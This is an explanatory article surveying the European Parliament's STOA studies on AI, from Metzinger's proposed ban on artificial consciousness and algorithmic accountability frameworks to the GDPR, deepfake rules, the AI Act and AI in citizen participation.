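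The proposed ban on creating artificial consciousness is the most unusual item. Metzinger wanted politicians to understand that intelligence and consciousness are different. A conscious machine might suffer, and it would have no legal status, no political representation, and no ethics committee to consider its interests. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale. Brundage discussed the same problem more briefly and suggested designing AI systems so that they cannot suffer, even if they turn out to be conscious.

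Metzinger's proposed ban would be difficult to apply. An official would have to decide which projects risk creating consciousness, and Metzinger himself stressed how uncertain and divided the field was. He also asked the EU to fund research on computational models of consciousness, self-awareness and suffering, and some of that research might well fall under the ban.

He thought present incentives made global cooperation on safety very unlikely, and that it might already be too late to prevent an arms race. Häggström has since argued that this kind of pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect their rivals to race ahead have less reason to hold back. Häggström thought the effect was much weaker for pessimism about solving alignment, because researchers would keep studying such an interesting problem anyway.

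The AI Act, now the EU's main law on AI, later introduced binding rules. It does not cover two of Metzinger's main requests, because it exempts military systems and has no rules on artificial consciousness.

### Three studies from 2020

After the 2018 collection, STOA's general work on AI focused on systems that already existed. The briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019) described self-replicating robots with extreme implications for humanity as a "speculated and unlikely future" and contrasted them with AI tools for diagnosing cancer. In 2020 STOA published three longer studies, two on ethics and one on AI as a whole.

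*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field in March. Its six authors, from the University of the West of England's Science Communication Unit, reviewed academic literature, ethical guidelines and national AI strategies published up to May 2019, and interviewed two specialists. They found that organisations had published at least 22 sets of ethical principles for AI and robotics since January 2017. Only one published standard dealt specifically with the subject, a British guide to the ethical design of robots that listed 20 hazards.

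The authors sorted the concerns in these guidelines into 12 categories of harm, including emotional harm, environmental damage and existential risk. They described all existing AI as "narrow", meaning that each system could typically do only one specialised task. They described artificial general intelligence (AGI), comparable to human intelligence, as a long-term research goal. They thought almost all the ethical issues they surveyed arose from AI's interaction with humans, and they examined healthcare robots, driverless cars and weapons in more detail.

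All the initiatives in the study gave priority to human rights and well-being. The study questioned whether the two main international frameworks, from the EU's expert group on AI and the OECD, were sufficient. It pointed to gaps in how they dealt with the environment, human psychology, inequality and bias at work, democracy and finance. It also criticised existing guidelines for paying too little attention to sharing the benefits of AI, assigning responsibility and preventing the exploitation of workers. The options brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), presented these gaps as subjects for future laws, regulations or guidelines.

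A review of this kind is good evidence of what institutions were worried about in 2019 and what they had overlooked. It does not reliably show how serious each danger is, because the writers of different guidelines may have copied concerns from one another. Nor can it settle disputes between experts. On jobs, for example, Bird and colleagues cited a survey of 1,896 experts in which 48% expected robots and software to displace large numbers of workers, while the other 52% thought that technology would not destroy more jobs than it created by 2025. Bird and colleagues concluded only that AI would affect many sectors.

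Aimee van Wynsberghe, a specialist in the ethics of robots, wrote *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*, published in June 2020. STOA had asked for recommendations that would put existing ethical principles into practice, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020). She treated the introduction of AI as a social experiment on the public. The study was narrower than the March survey because it addressed public bodies that use AI and the companies that supply them. EPTA's *Artificial intelligence* explains that the public sector needs particularly high standards of transparency, democratic values and legitimacy.

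Her policy options started from the idea that an organisation should systematically record its ethical decisions about an AI system before putting it into use. If the system later harmed someone, investigators could see which risks the organisation had considered and which it had accepted. The record would not improve those decisions, and it would help only if somebody had the authority to inspect it. The proposal is still more practical than another set of principles, because a public body could require such a record before buying a system.

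Boucher wrote the third study himself, also in June 2020. *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020) explained AI techniques for non-specialists, reviewed their effects and listed more than 100 possible measures. It divided the techniques into three waves. In the first, human experts write rules for a computer to follow. In the second, which includes today's neural networks, algorithms learn from data. The third consists of speculative future techniques, including AGI. Boucher wrote that AGI was "not possible with current technology" and would need a fundamental advance, perhaps from quantum computing, advanced evolutionary methods or the emulation of a brain.

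He likewise divided the problems into present and speculative ones. The present ones included biased algorithms, decisions that nobody can explain, the concentration of resources in uncompetitive markets, and some military uses. He saw them as a balance between using AI too little, which misses its benefits, and using it where it works badly. The speculative ones included AI that escapes human control, directs its own development or becomes conscious. These depended on developments that "might never happen", but he thought discussing them could help people prepare for more moderate trends. The present problems and opportunities fill about eleven pages of the study, and the speculative ones about three.

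Speculative problems are hard to separate consistently from the rest. Boucher listed major job losses among them, but also concluded that citizens could increasingly feel AI's effects on employment. Bird and colleagues discussed employment first among AI's effects on society. Loss of control and artificial emotions also fall into the same category, although the first could be catastrophic and the second might be harmless. When lawmakers decide what to prepare for, the possible damage matters as well as the likelihood.

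Boucher's measures covered regulation, technology and society, with seven themes for each. They ranged from liability rules and stronger competition to better data, education and more diverse workplaces. He also set out broader choices: whether to write laws specifically for AI or update laws that apply to every technology, whether to create new institutions, and whether to act at national, EU or international level. The study offered options more than a plan, though he did recommend that Europe "run its own AI race" with safeguards, smaller companies and a say for citizens. He also wanted people to name the particular technology they were discussing, because the term "AI" was so broad that it hindered debate.

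The division into waves has held up less well than the list of present problems. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots belong to Boucher's second wave because they are neural networks that learn from data, but they can do too many things to fit his description of that wave as narrow. He had expected such breadth to require a different technology.

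## Studies of how to govern AI

While Häggström and Bentley argued about machines that nobody had built, other STOA studies covered software that companies and public bodies were already using to make decisions about people, and the rules that should apply to it. Two of these studies, one on accountability and one on data protection, came out before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### Accountability for automated decisions

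The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) reviews research, laws, industry standards and press investigations. Its main author was Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. The study defines an "algorithmic system" as the algorithms, data and interface that together determine an outcome for somebody. Under this definition, a system can be biased because of its data even when its code has no faults.

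They defined transparency as access to anything that gives insight into how a system performs, such as its code, logic, model, goals or decision variables. Transparency can be global, covering the system's behaviour for any input, or local, explaining one particular result. Accountability is a wider arrangement in which an organisation commits itself to legal and ethical obligations, explains and demonstrates how it meets them, and puts matters right when it fails. A person or an organisation is always ultimately responsible, however complicated the software.

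Koene and colleagues regarded transparency as a tool with drawbacks. If a search engine published its ranking criteria, companies could use them to push their own pages up the results. Publishing source code often explains little, because even experts may be unable to say why a complex model produced a certain answer. Testing can work better. An auditor can submit the same loan application repeatedly, changing one detail each time, to see which change alters the decision. This does not require looking inside the model, but the auditor would have to vary more than the obvious details, since a model can infer a person's ethnicity from an address.

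The team doubted that customers or competition would make companies accountable, because most people do not understand these systems well enough to choose between them. It also found no convincing evidence that self-regulation would be enough. It proposed four policy options: public awareness, accountability in the public sector, regulation and liability in the private sector, and global coordination.

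To raise awareness, the team wanted education, short standard notices about automated decisions, similar to nutrition labels, and technical help for journalists who investigate algorithms. These journalists often have to reverse-engineer commercial software, which copyright law or a licence may forbid, so the team also wanted legal protection for those who do it in the public interest.

For the public sector, the main proposal was the algorithmic impact assessment. A public authority would first publish its own definition of an algorithmic system, invite comments on it, and use it to decide which systems to assess. It would then go through seven steps:

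1. Announce the system's purpose, scope and intended use, with a timetable, or publish a decision not to review it.
2. Assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the people affected, and publish the results with plans for reducing the harm.
3. Publish a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access once the system is running.
4. Explain the findings to the public and invite comments.
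5. Deal with the concerns raised and publish the final assessment.
6. Repeat the assessment regularly, because systems and their uses change.
7. Let people challenge the authority if it fails to fix the problems or wrongly exempts a system.

The procedure has an obvious weakness, since the authority judges a system that it already wants to use. It relies on outsiders to correct for this through public comments, researchers' access and the right of challenge. It also relies on suppliers, who hold much of the information, so the team wanted public bodies to make disclosure a condition of buying a system.

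The team thought that requiring the same procedure of every company would be disproportionate to the risks. It proposed a specialised regulator that would classify systems by the harm they could do and whether it could be reversed. Where the harm could be severe and irreversible, the company would have to carry out an impact assessment. Where it was of medium severity, the provider would accept strict liability, meaning it would pay for damage even if it was not at fault, and could reduce that liability by having the system certified. Companies could submit their assessments to the regulator in confidence to protect trade secrets. That is understandable, but it removes most of the outside scrutiny that makes the public version credible, and makes the process depend heavily on the regulator's competence.

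Global coordination was partly a response to trade negotiations over e-commerce agreements that would restrict access to information about proprietary algorithms. These restrictions could undermine domestic transparency rules.

Two researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, wrote a companion study on algorithmic decisions. They wanted to make providers and operators prove that their systems met the requirements. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2019), they also proposed giving oversight agencies the right to examine source code and, if necessary, training data.

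### Can AI comply with data protection law?

Koene and colleagues thought that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would probably not be enough to govern algorithms. A year later, *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (Sartor, 2020) considered the opposite worry, that the GDPR might be too strict for AI. Giovanni Sartor, a law professor at the European University Institute in Florence, wrote the study with Francesca Lagioia. Eva Kaili had proposed the study (Kritikos, 2020).

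The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to use no more data than those purposes require. Machine learning benefits from huge amounts of data, often collected for some other reason. But Sartor concluded that the two could be reconciled and that the GDPR needed no major changes. He mainly criticised the regulation for being vague. Companies must balance competing interests themselves and face heavy penalties if they get it wrong, which could deter small firms from trying anything new. He wanted data protection authorities to issue much more specific guidance.

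His solution depends on distinguishing between using personal data to train a model and using it to apply the finished model to an individual. Suppose an online furniture shop lets customers pay in instalments. It has their addresses, orders and payment histories, which it gathered to deliver the furniture and collect the money. It now wants to train a model to predict which customers will miss payments.

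The shop cannot rely on its sales contracts, because it does not need the model to carry them out. Any consent that customers gave for handling their orders does not extend to the new purpose either. The shop therefore has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The GDPR lists five factors to consider:

- the link between the two purposes;
- the context in which the shop collected the data;
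- how sensitive the data are;
- the possible consequences for customers;
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes.

The law presumes that statistical uses are compatible, but only if nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular people. A study of how missed payments vary by season would probably qualify. The shop plans to score individual customers, so relying on the presumption would be unwise. On Sartor's reasoning, the training could still pass the test, because one customer's record hardly changes the model and the training itself has little effect on that customer. The priority at this stage is preventing misuse of the data, so the shop should replace names with codes, keep the records secure and anonymise them when the model is finished.

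Sartor thought that the shop would also need a legal basis for the training. It could probably claim a "legitimate interest", which may be commercial, as long as the customers' interests do not outweigh it. It must also tell customers about the new purpose before training begins. The GDPR waives this duty where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but only if the data came from someone other than those people. Sartor found that distinction hard to justify.

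Applying the model to a customer is profiling and has to meet stricter tests. The predicted risk is new personal data about that customer, who may lose the chance to pay in instalments because of it. Sartor thought that people's interests should have priority here and that a company should ask for their consent and let them opt out. He also thought companies that profile people should be required to make reasonable inferences from acceptable and reliable data, and to explain individual decisions as far as technology and cost allow.

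This separation is useful but less secure than it looks. Sartor assumed that a trained model contains only general correlations and no personal data, but Koene and colleagues had warned that someone might be able to reverse-engineer a model and find out what data went into it. If someone could do that with the shop's model, anonymising the original records would not protect the customers. Sartor also pointed out that, although each record has little effect alone, together the records allow the shop to judge everyone who resembles its past customers, and the GDPR does not explicitly protect groups.

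### Deepfakes and influence on the AI Act

*Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a STOA study by van Huijstee, van Boheemen, Das and several colleagues, responded to the draft AI Act. The draft required people who made deepfakes to label them, but put no such duty on the companies that supplied the software. The options brief, published by the European Parliamentary Research Service under the same title in 2021, suggested making those companies build labelling into their products. Labelling matters most for malicious deepfakes, but the people who make them try to avoid detection, so a duty that falls only on makers is weakest in those cases. The brief also raised the possibility of classifying deepfake software as high-risk.

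The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 resembles some of STOA's options and departs from others.

| STOA option | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Public bodies assess systems before use, with public comment and a right to challenge (Koene and colleagues) | Public bodies and some private firms assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems; public comment is not compulsory |
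| Strict liability for medium-risk systems (Koene and colleagues) | No rules on compensation |
| Oversight agencies can examine source code and, if necessary, training data (European Parliamentary Research Service) | Authorities can examine the training data of high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, their source code |
| Companies explain individual automated decisions (Sartor) | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems |
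| Software companies build in labelling for deepfakes (European Parliamentary Research Service) | Providers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content; users must disclose deepfakes, with exceptions |
| Deepfake software counts as high-risk (European Parliamentary Research Service) | Deepfake software is not on the high-risk list |

The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament's legislative term* (2024) says that STOA "has been feeding the discussions" in Parliament that led to the AI Act. It also calls the panel's work "fundamental" in preparing discussions of other digital laws, including the Data Act and the Digital Services Act. The hub belongs to the unit that manages STOA's studies, and its statement names no study, meeting or amendment as an example.

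The more modest claim, that STOA's work fed discussions, is well supported. The accountability team presented its work to MEPs on 25 October 2018, months before publication, according to its own notice, UnBias' *Presentation of "a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency"* (2018). On 4 February 2020, about two weeks before the Commission's White Paper on AI, a speaker at an event in the Parliament set out options from both 2019 studies, including a framework for impact assessments. The slides are available as Knowledge4Innovation's *Algorithmic decision-making* (2020). The advisory board also met to discuss the draft in 2021. Together, these events are good evidence that STOA's ideas were available to lawmakers at the right time.

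It is much harder to show that the studies changed the law. Koene and colleagues took impact assessments from practice in environmental and privacy law, and cited an existing proposal for algorithmic ones. They also described risk-based regulation as the common approach to technology. Lawmakers could have found both ideas without STOA. Legal scholars had also been debating for years whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

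If the brief influenced the Act, it was most likely through the rule on marking AI-generated content, since the brief identified a specific gap in the draft that the final Act largely filled. But image generators and chatbots became popular during the negotiations, which gave lawmakers an obvious reason to want such a rule. A citation of the brief in a committee report would be better evidence of influence than this resemblance, though it would prove only that someone involved in the drafting knew of the brief.

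### Generative AI in science

On 29 April 2025 STOA held a workshop on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and its use in scientific research. *Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025) summarises the arguments. Officials at the workshop mostly discussed investment. Maria Cristina Russo of the Commission described plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI and a new resource for AI in science called RAISE. Francesca Campolongo of the Joint Research Centre said Europe was at the forefront of AI research but turned too little of it into innovation.

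The researchers were more concerned about what AI might do to science. Sonia Contera of Oxford spoke about its effect on the exchange of information between scientists, and Lex Bouter of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam spoke about research integrity. Sebastián Ventura Soto of the University of Córdoba pointed out that new AI tools could also help with such problems. In the discussion afterwards, MEP Ana Vasconcelos raised the problem of fake publications and asked how reliably anyone could detect manipulation by AI.

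Elizabeth Gadd, who represented a coalition for reforming research assessment, wanted better ways of evaluating research. Scientists whose careers depend on how many papers they publish have a reason to produce more, which AI makes easy, and better detection of fake papers would not remove that incentive.

Lina Gálvez, STOA's first vice-chair, closed the workshop by announcing a study of open science and the effects of generative AI on scientific exchange. She said STOA would complement the work of the Commission and the Joint Research Centre, which were already promoting the use of AI in science. This is a sensible division of labour for a small unit, and it leaves STOA to study effects that those promoting AI have the least reason to examine.

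### AI and citizen participation

STOA's study of May 2026 dealt with AI as a possible tool for governing. In *EU civic engagement*, Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues (2026) examined how digital tools could help citizens take part in EU policymaking. They reviewed the literature, mapped 94 tools from around the world, studied 11 of them in depth and tested their ideas in a workshop with experts. They used AI for a preliminary analysis of 111 candidate tools, then checked the results by hand.

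The team sorted the tools' functions into ten groups, including surveys, petitions, forums, joint writing and video meetings. It found that a tool can handle almost any topic but allows only certain kinds of participation. A survey can reach thousands of people but gives them no chance to persuade one another. Institutions should therefore decide what result they need before they choose the software. Most tools rely heavily on written text, which excludes people who read or write poorly. Online participation can still be expensive, because somebody has to recruit, moderate and support the participants.

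The most important finding was that participants became frustrated and lost trust when institutions did not say how they would use their contributions. The 11 cases included two of the EU's own channels, the European Citizens' Initiative and the Commission's consultation website. The team found that the permanent channels it studied had low public awareness and poor accountability. With only 11 selected cases, the study can show how these failures happen but not how common they are.

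AI was mostly used in the background to transcribe conversations, translate, and group or summarise comments. Bådum and colleagues thought translation had the most immediate potential because the EU has so many languages, although they found no successful use of live speech translation in citizen participation. They also saw promise in chatbots that answer questions from a set of checked documents. However, these chatbots may give participants different information, which is a problem when people are supposed to deliberate from the same facts.

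The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, one of the 11 cases, uses software to moderate group discussions. It manages speaking turns and detects abusive language, but it does not ask participants to explain their reasons the way a good human moderator would. The team concluded that AI was still too immature to replace human facilitators. Models have improved considerably since the team completed its manuscript in January 2026, so this judgement may not last.

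Their other objection applies however good the models are. Bjørn Bedsted of the Danish organisation DemocracyX, a co-author, explained it in the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026). When citizens deliberate, they negotiate and decide together what their conclusions are. An AI system that collects their separate opinions and writes the conclusion takes that power from them. By the same logic, he said, AI could replace elected politicians. His objection applies equally to officials or researchers who summarise thousands of comments, so it is an argument for deliberation over mass consultation. It does not apply to AI that translates or takes notes while people talk to each other.

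The first of the study's ten policy options concern institutions, and later ones concern the software. Before each exercise, the EU should state what mandate citizens have and how policymakers will respond. Parliament could create permanent structures for dialogue with citizens instead of relying on pilot projects. The team also compared a system shared by the Parliament, the Commission and the Council with one run by a single institution. A shared system would have broader legitimacy, but the three institutions might agree only on a weak mandate. A single institution could make a clearer commitment, but the results would inform only its own position.

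The team offered the EU three approaches to AI: invest early and accept some failures, adopt tools as they become established, or wait until others have solved the main problems. It did not choose between them, but insisted on human oversight in every case. Early investment is easier to defend for translation than for summaries meant to represent what citizens think, because the EU institutions already have experience with translating written text and people can check the output.

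STOA held a workshop on the study on 9 June 2026 (European Science-Media Hub, *Civic AI*, 2026). Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, wanted to use AI to help citizens understand decisions and help institutions understand citizens. He called for action at European level because large, profit-driven companies dominate the digital sector (Schröter, *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a means of bringing institutions*, 2026).

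Peter Mechels, who leads the Fedivariety project, agreed with Bedsted that technology was not the main obstacle. He said that without a real mandate and a visible response, even the best platform becomes "another form of democratic theatre". Marco Cappato, president of the campaign group Eumans, emphasized the tools more. He described collecting signatures on euthanasia in Italy, where campaigners had to use paper forms and have a public official present. His example complicates Mechels's argument a little, because digital signatures already existed but the rules kept people from using them.
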